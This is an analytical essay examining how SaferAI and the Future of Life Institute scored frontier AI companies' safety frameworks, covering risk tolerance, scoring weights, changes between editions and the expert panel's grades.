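xAI's score of 0 reflected how little the company had published about risk management. Campos hoped this was temporary, and offered to update the score if xAI published something within six months. Until then, the same score could describe a company that does nothing and one that does a great deal in secret, and the word "non-existent" fits only the company that does nothing.

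### Why SaferAI wanted a number for acceptable risk

Every company scored lowest on risk tolerance. SaferAI's *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) defines a risk tolerance as "a well-characterized level of risk that should not be exceeded". When it published the ratings, SaferAI wanted companies to express that level as the probability of harm multiplied by its severity, but found that none did.

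Its argument starts from promises companies have already made. For example, Anthropic wrote in a report on Claude 3 Opus that it aimed never to train or deploy a model with catastrophically dangerous abilities unless its safeguards brought the risk to society "below acceptable levels". Nobody can check this promise without knowing what level Anthropic considers acceptable.

SaferAI argued that a company chooses such a level whether it means to or not. When a company decides that certain protections are enough for a model with certain abilities, it accepts whatever risk remains and exposes people outside the company to that risk, even if it has never calculated it.

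SaferAI illustrated the consequences with a kind of conversation it had often come across. One person thinks Anthropic's ASL-3 is too dangerous, and describes a threat that could kill more than a million people and is quite likely even with the ASL-3 protections. The second person puts the chance at only about 5%. When the first asks whether 5% is acceptable, the second says yes, because nobody could get it much lower and the risk of doing nothing is at least as high.

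The two people disagree about facts and about values. Further tests of the model might persuade both of them that the chance is 5%, but no test could settle whether to go ahead, because one would accept a 5% chance of a million deaths (50,000 expected deaths) and the other would not. If a company publishes only a capability threshold, readers see neither its estimate of the danger nor how much danger it would tolerate, so they can't tell which to challenge.

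SaferAI therefore wanted companies to reverse the order, first stating how much risk they would tolerate and then deriving capability thresholds from that tolerance. Each threshold would be paired with a mitigation objective that keeps the risk tolerable once a model crosses it. Companies would use scenarios with estimated probabilities to connect these pairs to the tolerance.

For example, suppose a company will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 or more people, the most lenient limit in the survey that Anderson-Samways and colleagues cited. It considers one scenario, in which terrorists steal a model and use it to make a biological weapon. To use an invented figure, suppose its experts estimate that terrorists who stole a model with a certain level of ability would have a 5% chance of carrying out an attack on that scale. The company must then keep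 the annual chance of theft at or below 0.2%, because 5% of 0.2% is 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. That level of ability is the capability threshold, and security good enough to hold the chance of theft to 0.2% is the mitigation objective. If other scenarios also counted toward the 1 in 10,000 limit, the limit on theft would have to be stricter.

Stelling and colleagues add that an explicit tolerance makes it easier to notice when a company relaxes its standards. If the company in the example later allowed a 1% annual chance of theft, readers who knew its tolerance could work out that it was now accepting five times as much risk, or that it now thought the terrorists less likely to succeed. If they knew only the security measures, they might see only a change in technical wording.

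SaferAI expected other benefits. To estimate a scenario's probability, experts must spell out who would attack and how, which helps testers decide which abilities to look for. A regulator could keep the same level of acceptable risk as the technology changed, but would have to keep revising a list of capability thresholds. The public could compare the risk from AI with the risks it accepts from other industries.

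But multiplying probability by severity gives the same result for a 5% chance of a million deaths as for the certainty of 50,000 deaths, and many people would consider one much worse than the other. The limits that Anderson-Samways and colleagues cited avoid this problem by setting a maximum probability for events above a certain size. A company could do the same and set a stricter limit for larger disasters.

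The person who accepted a 5% risk also raised the problem of competition. If a less careful rival would build the same model anyway, a company might argue that holding back wouldn't make the world safer. A fixed tolerance doesn't answer that argument, but a company that had stated one would have to make the argument in public and explain how much extra risk it thought competition could justify.

### Are the estimates too uncertain to use?

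The obvious objection is that nobody can estimate these probabilities, because no one has ever used an AI model to kill a million people and there are no past cases to count. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that data are sparse or absent, particularly for unlikely but severe risks, and that developers may have to ask experts for estimates. It also says that researchers have hardly explored how to do this properly for frontier AI, or what the method's limits are. SaferAI itself conceded that there was little public research on modelling the risks, eliciting estimates from experts or finding baseline data.

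The uncertainty matters in the example of the stolen model because the experts' estimates could be ten times too high or ten times too low, and the company would get very different instructions in each case.

| Chance that the terrorists succeed | Highest acceptable chance of theft per year |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2%, or once in 50 years |
| 5% | 0.2%, or once in 500 years |
| 50% | 0.02%, or once in 5,000 years |

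A company eager to launch its model could pick the optimistic expert and conclude that its existing security was good enough. It could then cite a strict tolerance and a calculation that appeared to meet it.

SaferAI replies with the example of nuclear power, where engineers began to calculate the probability of reactor accidents while their estimates were still poor. According to SaferAI, producing the estimates forced experts to publish their methods, which let outsiders criticise them. The experts then refined the methods with regulators and came to understand much better how reactors can fail. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI compares current AI risk management to nuclear safety before 1975, which also relied on qualitative judgement.

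The comparison supports SaferAI on one point, which is that a bad estimate is more useful when others can criticise it than when it is hidden. SaferAI suspected that some developers were already making such estimates but keeping them private because numbers seem unserious. If so, those developers were probably relying on too few experts, and commercial competition gave those experts a reason to underestimate the danger. An outsider who saw a company's figure of 0.5% could at least ask where it came from.

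Estimates for AI may not improve as they did for reactors. Engineers can collect data on how often a valve or a pump fails, and a reactor runs for decades without changing much, whereas terrorists choose their methods and adapt to defences, and companies replace their models within months. Stelling and colleagues themselves point out that traditional industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents, and that some AI disasters could be irreversible or global. Estimates for AI would therefore come too late if they improved only after several catastrophes.

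SaferAI has since tried its proposal on a risk where more data exist. Papadatos describes nine probabilistic models of AI-enabled cyberattacks, which SaferAI presents as a first attempt. Cyberattacks are a sensible place to start because they happen often, so researchers can compare a model's predictions with events. Success with cyberattacks would not show that the same methods work for engineered pandemics, where experts would have little to rely on beyond their own judgement.

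A company can also state a tolerance without a precise number. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that risk management standards allow qualitative, semi-quantitative and quantitative measures, depending on the purpose. When Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve companies in 2025, they looked for measurable conditions, whether numerical or not, and every company scored below 25% on defining a tolerance. Companies that distrust numerical estimates could have described acceptable outcomes in testable words, but hardly any had.

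SaferAI's argument for disclosing a risk tolerance is therefore stronger than its argument for trusting the calculations that follow. A company can decide that it would never knowingly accept a 5% chance of a million deaths even if it has no reliable way to tell 5% from 1%. If the company published that decision, the parties in SaferAI's example would no longer have to argue about how much risk it accepts, only about the evidence.

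### What the rating left out

The October 2024 rating did not cover internal governance, such as who makes decisions and who can overrule them. SaferAI thought governance mattered but worried about counting it twice. For example, if a strong board leads a company to set better thresholds, the company already gets points for those thresholds.

This reasoning works best when governance has already affected what a company does. A published framework is mostly a set of promises about the future, and good governance makes the company more likely to keep them under commercial pressure. Two companies with identical thresholds would have received the same scores for them even if only one had a board able to block a launch. OpenAI also got no direct credit for the drills and the board's veto, which SaferAI had praised a few months earlier. SaferAI promised to address governance in its next edition,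 and the 2025 paper on its risk management framework made governance a fourth function.

When the ratings came out, one reader objected to the focus on leading companies. The reader expected the risk from the open-source community, which builds on models such as Meta's, to grow faster than the risk from any responsible company. Every company on SaferAI's list could earn a high score, and others could still catch up a few years later without any safeguards. SaferAI could reflect part of this problem in Meta's score, but a rating of individual companies doesn't cover people who work outside them.

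SaferAI also confirmed that it had not yet accounted for Anthropic's rewritten October 2024 policy, so the score of 2.2 applies to the September 2023 policy.

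## How weights and criteria produce a SaferAI score

SaferAI's first ratings were grades out of 5. *Towards quantitative AI risk management* describes the rating system as an adaptation of its risk management framework. For the second edition, on 17 July 2025, SaferAI switched to percentages, built each score from 65 criteria and added governance. Stelling and colleagues later published the full method and applied it to twelve companies. Readers can use their tables to trace a score from the mark for a single criterion to the final percentage.

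### From 65 marks to one percentage

The criteria fall under four dimensions, each worth 25% of the total.

| Dimension | Criteria | What the scorers look for |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 9 | A list of known dangers, a search for unknown ones, and models of how each could lead to harm |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 15 | A stated risk tolerance, and thresholds derived from it |
| Risk treatment | 21 | Specific protections, evidence that they are good enough, and continued monitoring |
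| Risk governance | 20 | Who decides, who can challenge the decision, who audits it, and what the company discloses |

The thresholds under analysis come in pairs, as SaferAI proposed in 2024. One applies to a key risk indicator, such as a model's test result, and the other to a key control indicator, such as the share of harmful requests the model refuses.

For each criterion, the scorer chooses one of seven marks. A framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for partial treatment, 50% for adequate treatment with important gaps, 75% for thorough treatment with minor gaps, 90% for excellent treatment and 100% for the highest possible standard. Stelling and colleagues made the steps smaller at both ends because they think judgements in the middle are inherently coarser.

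Each criterion has a checklist. To score well on the known-risks criterion, for example, a framework should cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, automated AI research and loss of control, and should divide loss of control into more specific dangers. A company gets further credit for citing the literature it used. It can leave a risk out without losing marks if it justifies the omission well enough under a second criterion.

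According to the first version of the paper, one researcher scored every company on the first three dimensions, which contain 45 of the 65 criteria. Another scored governance, and two more then reviewed the scores. Using the same researcher for every company helps consistency, but if that researcher was strict or lenient about a certain kind of promise, this would affect all twelve companies' scores.

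SaferAI then weights each mark by how important it thinks the criterion is. A criterion's share of the total is its own weight multiplied by the weights above it in the table, so the shares differ widely.

| Criterion | Weights multiplied | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Justifies leaving out certain risks | 25% × 40% × 50% | 5% |
| Halts development if protections fall short | 25% × 65% × 20% | 3.25% |
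| Involves external auditors | 25% × 20% × 50% | 2.5% |
| Defines a risk tolerance in words | 25% × 35% × 80% × 33% | 2.3% |
| Tests models often enough | 25% × 50% × 40% × 25% | 1.25% |
| Promises not to interfere with evaluation findings | 25% × 50% × 10% × 15% | 0.19% |

A good explanation of omitted risks adds about 27 times as much to a company's SaferAI score as a promise not to suppress evaluation findings. None of the twelve companies makes that promise, and a company that did would gain less than a fifth of a point. Part of the difference arises because nine criteria share the 25% weight for risk identification, while 21 share the 25% for risk treatment.

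Testing frequency, which clearly separated the three original frameworks, also has little effect on the overall score. Anthropic scored 100% on it, while OpenAI, which no longer had its rule of testing at every doubling of effective compute, scored 0%. That difference is worth 1.25 points out of 100.

A few criteria don't fit into the weighted averages. For containment, meaning the protection of model weights, and for deployment, SaferAI gives a company credit either for its own measures or for strong outside verification, whichever scores higher. In the paper, no company scored higher for outside verification than for its own measures. The Emirati company G42, for example, got 30% for its deployment measures and 25% for outside verification of them, so the verification didn't raise its score.

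### One item worked through

The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* lists the marks that five companies received in July 2025 and that the institute used in its own index. The first item is risk tolerance, which SaferAI had called for in 2024. Three equally weighted criteria cover whether a company has defined its tolerance, and together they count for 80% of the item. The other 20% is for how the company set it, such as by consulting the public or regulators.

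| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined at least in words for most risks | 25% | 50% | 90% |
| Defined at least partly in numbers, as scenarios with probabilities | 0% | 10% | 75% |
| Defined fully in numbers, as severity times probability | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Average of the three | 8% | 20% | 72% |
| Multiplied by 80% | 6.7% | 16% | 57.3% |
| Process for setting the tolerance, multiplied by 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
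| **Score for the item** | **7%** | **16%** | **57%** |
| Points added to the company's total | 0.6 | 1.4 | 5.0 |

The last row follows from the item's weight, which is 35% of one dimension, or 8.75% of the total.

Two of the three criteria for defining a tolerance require numbers. Meta scored 90% on the third, which covers defining the tolerance in words, but it gave no numbers and got 24% for the item as a whole. With a perfect score on the third criterion alone, it would have got no more than 27%.

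xAI's numbers made up for weaknesses elsewhere. It scored 18% for turning its tolerance into thresholds and protections, which counts for the other 65% of the dimension. That was the lowest of the five companies and half of Anthropic's 36%. But xAI still finished ahead of Anthropic on the dimension as a whole, with 31% against 26%, because about 20 of its 31 points came from the tolerance. In the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), xAI has only 5% for identifying risks. It is hard to see how a company that has barely worked out what could go wrong can say how much risk it will accept, but in a weighted average the two scores simply add up.

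The 57% score measures how explicit xAI was about its tolerance. It doesn't show that the tolerance was low or that xAI had a way to stay within it.

Readers can't reproduce every July subtotal this way. xAI's three marks for thresholds on risk indicators were 50%, 75% and 0%, with weights of 45%, 45% and 10%, which should give 56%, but the table has 33%. Anthropic's marks should give 63%, but the table has 51%. This group makes up just under 5% of the total, so the discrepancies lowered xAI's score by about one point and Anthropic's by about half a point. In the paper, some companies' subtotals for the same group also don't match their marks and weights.

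### Twelve companies and two versions of the paper

TIME reported the July totals as 35% for Anthropic, 33% for OpenAI, 22% for Meta, 20% for Google DeepMind and 18% for xAI. SaferAI rated none of them better than "weak". The first of the paper's two versions has almost the same totals for these five companies and adds seven more companies. The second mentions events from February 2026 and changes some of the marks.

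| Company | July 2025 | Paper, first version | Paper, revised | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 35% | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | | 25% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 22% | 22% | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
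| Microsoft | | 19% | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% |
| Amazon | | 18% | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% |
| xAI | 18% | 17% | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | | 16% | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | | 11% | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver | | 10% | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% |
| Cohere | | 8% | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| *Median* | | 18.5% | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| *Best existing practices combined* | | 52% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

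The four right-hand columns come from the revised version.

For the last row, Stelling and colleagues took the highest mark any company earned on each criterion and combined them using the usual weights. A company that copied all these practices would score 54%, three times the median. Some of the best marks came from companies near the bottom of the table. Cohere, in last place, scored highest for giving priority to severe and probable risks. Amazon led on containment with 74%, and G42 was the only company with a formal risk committee at management level. Companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI earned the best mark on 16 of the 65 criteria.

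The composite's score rose from 52% to 54% because the revised version corrected an error, not because companies had adopted better practices. The first version gave the composite 30% for risk analysis, which was Meta's score. But its own figures for the two parts of that dimension, 23% and 48%, combine to 39%, the number in the revised version. This correction added about two points to the overall score, and lower marks for governance took away almost one.

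The gap between the composite and the median is largest in governance (75% against 20%) and smallest in risk analysis (39% against 17%). Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is because AI companies could copy the risk officers and internal auditors that banks, airlines and nuclear operators have had for decades. Nobody has yet worked out how to set and measure a risk tolerance for frontier AI, they suggest, so even the best company has little to offer there. If they are right, a low score in governance reflects worse on a company than an equally low score in risk analysis.

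In the first version, the text doesn't always match the tables. For example, the text lists Microsoft at 42% for governance, but in the table that is G42's score and Microsoft has 27%. The text also lists xAI at 33% for risk tolerance, while the table has 13%. The tables, preferably the revised ones, are the better source for quoting a score.

### The same policies, marked twice

xAI's score for risk tolerance fell from 57% in July to 13% in the paper, and two things had changed in between. xAI replaced its draft with a new framework in August 2025. SaferAI also made its criteria stricter, so that a company had to define its tolerance for "all" risks, not just "most" of them. Stelling and colleagues list the scores that xAI's rewrite lowered, and risk tolerance is not among them. This suggests that the stricter wording did much of the damage.

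Other companies' scores can roughly separate the two effects. According to Stelling and colleagues, only xAI and Google DeepMind updated their frameworks during the analysis. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got different marks for the same text, the criteria or the way scorers read them must have caused the difference.

| Company | New framework text? | Risk analysis, July 2025 | Risk analysis, revised paper | Change in points |
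|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | 26% | 21% | −5 |
| OpenAI | No | 34% | 28% | −6 |
| Meta | No | 36% | 27% | −9 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 31% | 21% | −10 |
| xAI | Yes | 31% | 21% | −10 |

Companies whose policy texts had not changed lost between five and nine points, so more than half of the ten-point fall at Google DeepMind and xAI would probably have happened even if they had not rewritten their policies. The mark for Meta's commitment to stop development fell by 40 percentage points, from 90% in July to 75% in the first version of the paper and 50% in the revised version.

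Google DeepMind's rewrite did matter in places. Its earlier framework named three internal councils that dealt with safety, and version 3.0 replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". The company's score for advice and challenge fell from 28% to 14%, while Meta's stayed at 21% and Anthropic's rose slightly. Google DeepMind also removed the example of doubling the pace of progress from its threshold for AI research. For the first time, it allowed itself to consider how much risk a model would add to the risk from competitors' models. xAI changed several promises from "would" to "may" and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

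Large changes in component scores can offset each other and leave the total almost unchanged. Google DeepMind's total was 20% both before and after the rewrite, and xAI's moved by only two points, although its score for identification rose from 5% to 22%. Part of that rise may come from the change in method, since the July edition had 12 criteria for identification and the paper has nine.

Meta's marks in the July tables are also hard to reconcile with its total of 22%. The four dimensions have equal weight, so marks of 33%, 36% and 15% on three of them would leave only 4% for risk treatment. In the paper, the same policy earned 20% for risk treatment. The marks that the Future of Life Institute published may therefore come from a different round of scoring than the totals in the press.

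### Why Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored below their 2024 ratings

Anthropic's score fell from 44% in October 2024 to 35% in July 2025, and Google DeepMind's fell from about 28% to 20%. TIME attributes Anthropic's decline partly to changes in the company's policy. SaferAI told the magazine that a more detailed rating method also explained some of the differences in scores.

The policy change concerned insider threats, meaning theft by people with access to the company's systems. Days before releasing its Claude 4 models, Anthropic removed its commitment to deal with these threats by the time it released models that capable. Campos called this "very bad process".

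However, the change can't account for the whole fall. Under the paper's weights, the containment criteria together make up about six points of the total. Anthropic still earned 40% for containment measures and 30% for the related thresholds. Even if its earlier wording had deserved full marks on all of these criteria, losing that wording would have lowered its score by about four points, less than half of the nine-point fall. Anthropic had also rewritten its whole policy since the 2024 rating, so other changes could have contributed.

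The new governance dimension raised Anthropic's score, so it doesn't explain the company's fall either. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) gives Anthropic 48%, far above its total. Anthropic averaged about 31% on the other three dimensions, which SaferAI had also used in 2024, a fall of about 13 points. Google DeepMind scored 16% for governance, which lowered its total by about a point.

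In 2024 SaferAI counted model cards and research papers as well as frameworks, but in 2025 it counted only frameworks. Stelling and colleagues chose the narrower scope so that large companies wouldn't benefit from publishing more. They also regard a framework as a lasting commitment, whereas a model card describes what a company did once. A company with good research and a vague policy would lose points under this change, and Campos described Google DeepMind as doing some good safety research but making few solid commitments.

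Campos also criticised Google DeepMind for releasing Gemini 2.5 without safety information, calling it an "egregious failure". Such a failure doesn't change the percentage under a method that scores only a framework's text.

The narrower scope is probably the largest cause of Google DeepMind's fall and a substantial cause of Anthropic's. But OpenAI, which also publishes model cards and research, did not score lower. SaferAI would have to score the old texts with the new criteria to confirm the effect of the narrower scope, and neither the press reports nor the paper includes such a test. The percentages from 2024 and 2025 are therefore not reliable evidence of a trend in the quality of the policies.

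### The companies' replies and SaferAI's caveats

A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the ratings "don't take into account all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts". That is true, and SaferAI intended it. The spokesperson didn't dispute any particular mark in that reply, although SaferAI publishes its reasons so that companies can do so. Anthropic did not immediately respond, and TIME quotes no reply from OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

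Stelling and colleagues think low scores may be natural in such a young field, since the practices they use as a standard took other industries decades to develop. Managing AI risks well may also require methods that don't exist yet. When Semafor covered the July ratings, Campos acknowledged that writing plans down at all had been "a big step for many of these companies".

A company may also do more or less than its framework says. Some companies with small safety teams scored higher than companies with large ones. Stelling and colleagues suspect that a safety team without enough influence to shape a public commitment may also lack influence over decisions about risk. If so, the framework would still be informative. They also suggest that companies that don't build the most advanced models got good marks because they may find it easy to publish ambitious promises they are less likely to have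 to carry out soon.

They also distinguish two purposes that a framework can serve. Phrases such as "may consider" and plans to decide later are reasonable if a company uses its framework mainly to learn how to manage risk, but they are a serious weakness if regulators and the public are supposed to hold the company to the framework. SaferAI's criteria fit the second purpose better, so a company that wrote its framework for the first will score badly even if the framework works as intended.

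In the latest rewrite of its policy, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own if its protections weren't ready, and published extensive reasons for doing so. Stelling and colleagues praise this openness as an example for other companies. Their scores for Anthropic, 50% for its policy on halting development and 34% overall, apply to the earlier text.

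## The Future of Life Institute's expert panel grades

For the *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), Future of Life Institute staff collected evidence on six companies, and a panel of outside experts assigned letter grades based on it. The institute let the panel decide what mattered most, whereas SaferAI fixes its weights in advance.

The Future of Life Institute's panel graded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI. The institute picked companies it expected to be able to build the most powerful models by 2025, and added Zhipu, a Chinese firm, to make the index more representative of the world. It sorted 42 indicators into six domains, which count equally toward a company's overall grade regardless of how many indicators each domain has.

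| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, rewards for reporting flaws in models |
| Current Harms | 9 | Scores on safety benchmarks, watermarks, privacy, carbon offsets |
| Safety Frameworks | 8 | The contents of the published frameworks |
| Existential Safety Strategy | 4 | Plans and research for keeping very advanced AI under control |
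| Governance & Accountability | 10 | Company structure, protection for whistle-blowers, military work |
| Transparency & Communication | 5 | Lobbying, public statements about extreme risks |

The institute based the structure of the Safety Frameworks domain on publications by GovAI and METR. Adherence and assurance are headings from GovAI's rubric, and thresholds, evaluations, mitigations and pauses appear among METR's common elements. GovAI had proposed a letter grade for each of seven criteria, but each of the institute's graders gave a company one letter for the whole domain.

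### The graders and their instructions

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, invited the seven panellists: Yoshua Bengio, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Jessica Newman, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell. Six worked at universities, and Revanur ran Encode Justice, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. According to the web page for the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024), the panellists volunteered, and the institute favoured academics over people from industry to reduce conflicts of interest. The institute disclosed that Kasirzadeh had been an intern at DeepMind and a visiting researcher at Google.

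Some panellists set a very high bar. Russell objected that none of the companies' safety work provides "any kind of quantitative guarantee", and thought the current approach to building AI might never allow one. Krueger found it horrifying that companies whose leaders predict AI could end humanity had no strategy to prevent that. Engineers from the companies might have graded more kindly, but they would have had a conflict of interest in grading their employers or rivals.

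Staff gathered evidence from 14 May to 27 November 2024, using public documents and an 85-question survey. They then sent the panel about 30 pages of grading sheets and published the results on 11 December, so the graders had at most two weeks.

The institute asked panellists to grade on an absolute scale rather than rank the companies against each other. Panellists could weight the indicators as they saw fit and draw on outside knowledge, so the grades cannot be reproduced from the sheets alone. For example, suppose a grader would give a framework a D on seven of the eight headings and a B on assurance. With equal weights, the average is 1.25, a D. If the grader gives assurance as much weight as the other seven headings combined, the average is 2.0, a C.

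This freedom has some merit because a grader who finds a fatal flaw can base the grade on it. The institute lost some of that advantage by taking an unweighted average of the six domains.

### What the graders saw

The six-page sheet on safety frameworks covered the three companies that had published a framework. It summarised or quoted each framework under eight headings and linked to the full texts.

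| Heading | Anthropic, October 2024 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk domains | Thresholds for two: weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research | Four categories, plus a search for unknown risks | Four: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research |
| Thresholds | Both quoted in full | Four levels for cybersecurity only, as an example | All seven critical capability levels |
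| Evaluations | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, every six months, or on request | Every twofold rise or major breakthrough | Aim of every sixfold rise and every three months of fine-tuning |
| Decision making | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive, whom the board can overrule | A response plan, with nobody named to approve it |
| Mitigations | Headings of the ASL-3 standards | Tighter security by the time a model reaches "high" | Security levels from 0 to 4 that "may be applied" |
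| Conditional pauses | Interim measures first, then stronger restrictions | Limits tied to the ratings | A hold on work, or other steps |
| Adherence | Named officer, drills, anonymous reporting | Dedicated team, advisory group, yearly drills | "No relevant information" |
| Assurance | Yearly outside review of procedures | Independent audits of test results | Exploring how to involve outsiders |

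Anthropic's column describes the policy as rewritten in October, about six weeks before the evidence cutoff. The weapons threshold covered models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic would compare what such people could achieve with the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, assuming they had funding and up to a year but no specialist knowledge at the start. These details settle several questions left open by the phrase "substantially increase" in the first version, although a grader could still ask how much help is significant.

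A model could reach the AI research threshold by doing all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or by speeding up progress so much that effective compute grew as much in one year as it had in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic put average growth at roughly 35-fold a year, or 1,225-fold over two years, which it rounded to 1,000. For cyberattacks, Anthropic would investigate and run tests, but it did not commit in advance to any particular safeguards.

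The graders could also see how the company would make a decision. If Anthropic could argue that a model was below the thresholds, staff would write up the case and ask experts inside and outside the company for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, would then decide, and would inform the board and the company's trust before going ahead. If Anthropic could not make that case, it would apply the ASL-3 safeguards, check whether the model needed the still undefined ASL-4, and write another report on whether the safeguards worked.

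ASL-3 security was meant to protect the weights against most attackers, but Anthropic excluded state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company. The sheet listed the requirements by title, such as threat modelling, access controls and audits, but omitted most of the text beneath them, so graders had to open the policy to see how demanding the requirements were.

Anthropic's longest list of commitments was under adherence. It would practise pausing training and responding to thefts, share edited reports with staff, take anonymous complaints about breaches, and avoid agreements that stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. Under assurance, it would tell the US government if a model needed ASL-3 protections and publish summaries of its reports. About once a year, outsiders would check whether Anthropic had followed the main procedures, but they would not judge the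 outcomes. For example, a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written a report on a model without assessing whether its conclusion was right.

The entry "No relevant information" for Google DeepMind is a fair description of its framework, which assigned nobody to carry it out, but it is misleading about the company. Nine pages later, in the governance domain, the same sheets list two internal bodies at Google DeepMind: the Responsibility and Safety Council, which makes recommendations about developing and deploying models, and the AGI Safety Council, which works on extreme risks. Panellists could skip domains outside their expertise, so someone who graded only the frameworks might never have seen this.

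Staff also shortened the companies' texts unevenly. For brevity, they printed only one of OpenAI's four sets of risk levels and left out Google DeepMind's deployment measures. Like METR's earlier list, theirs gives Google DeepMind's security levels without the equivalents on RAND's scale. The panel later found that these two companies' frameworks lacked detail. The full documents support that criticism, but the sheet made the gap with Anthropic look somewhat wider than it was.

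### A scale that combines protection and oversight

| Grade | Would the framework keep risks acceptable? | Who would make sure the company follows it? |
|---|---|---|
| A | It rigorously guarantees this | Outsiders, with reliable powers of enforcement |
| B | Yes, with a high degree of confidence | Outsiders, through robust oversight |
| C | Probably | Outside oversight encourages compliance |
| D | It might, or the framework is still in development | Not mentioned |
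| F | No, or there is no plan to develop a framework | Not mentioned |

A single letter grade covers both whether a framework would work and whether outsiders monitor it. A framework that would probably work but that no outsider monitors falls somewhere between a C and a D, and graders had to decide for themselves where to put it. No company acting alone could earn an A in 2024, because a voluntary policy has no external enforcement.

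The words "probably" and "might" are also open to interpretation. One grader may give a D to a framework that has a 40% chance of preventing unacceptable risk because it might work, while another may give it an F because nobody should accept those odds.

### The framework grades and the panel's reasons

| Company | Framework published by December 2024? | Average | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 1.67 | D+ |
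| OpenAI | Yes | 0.90 | D- |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 0.80 | D- |
| Meta | No | 0.35 | F |
| xAI | No | 0.35 | F |
| Zhipu AI | No | 0.35 | F |

The panel judged that none of the three frameworks would protect the public from unacceptable risk, although it thought they would have some effect. It considered Anthropic's the most comprehensive because that framework gave more guidance on how to carry out its commitments. Anthropic's plans for outside oversight were also the best of the three, though still insufficient. The panel found that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's documents had too little detail for outsiders to tell whether they would work.

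Several experts argued that without strong external review, nobody could trust a company to report its own risk levels accurately. One wanted a more precise description of catastrophic events and clearer thresholds. The panel also thought all three companies had left the details of a pause too vague, and one grader suggested that outside events and expert opinion should be able to trigger a pause. The comments come from the panel as a group, and the institute published average grades rather than individual ones, so readers can't tell which fault lowered a company's grade most.

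The averages give some information about the individual grades, including how many there were. The Future of Life Institute's scale runs from 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A- and 3.3 for a B+ down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. The institute reported only that every domain had at least four graders. Five or seven grades on this scale cannot average 0.35, and four cannot average Google DeepMind's 0.80. If every grader assessed all six companies and used only the published grade values, there must have been six graders.

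With six graders, OpenAI's average of 0.90 means its grades add up to 5.4, and Google DeepMind's average of 0.80 means its grades add up to 4.8. That difference of 0.6 would result if two graders each put OpenAI one step higher, say a D against a D-, and the other four rated the companies equally. OpenAI's second place on frameworks is therefore a weak result. Anthropic's grades add up to 10.0, and no single grader's opinion could account for its 4.6 lead over OpenAI.

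### An F for having no framework yet

A D, worth 1.0, was the grade for a framework that a company was still developing and had not published. Meta, xAI and Zhipu had all promised in Seoul to publish a framework. xAI had told the institute that it was writing its framework and had already set thresholds for expert-level knowledge of viruses and for cyberattacks that endanger critical infrastructure. On a literal reading of the scale, xAI should have received a D, and Meta and Zhipu had a reasonable claim to one.

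An average of 0.35 from six graders can only mean three D-'s and three F's, so no grader gave any of these companies the D that the scale provided for. Half the graders may have decided that a promise made at a summit did not count as a plan, and the other half that it deserved some credit but less than the scale allowed. xAI received no extra credit for its progress.

The two weaker published frameworks, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's, also averaged less than a D, so a grader who followed the scale literally would have ranked an unpublished framework above both. The panel avoided this by marking the absent frameworks down, which seems sensible, but it means that the published definitions don't fully explain the grades.

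### Why Google DeepMind came second overall

A plain average of the six domain scores reproduces the overall scores of the three companies that had frameworks.

| Domain | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Google DeepMind's lead over OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 2.67 | 2.10 | 2.10 | 0.00 |
| Current Harms | 2.83 | 2.50 | 1.68 | 0.82 |
| Safety Frameworks | 1.67 | 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
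| Existential Safety Strategy | 1.57 | 1.10 | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| Governance & Accountability | 2.42 | 1.68 | 1.43 | 0.25 |
| Transparency & Communication | 1.63 | 1.13 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Sum | 12.79 | 9.31 | 7.92 | 1.39 |
| **Average** | **2.13** | **1.55** | **1.32** | **0.23** |

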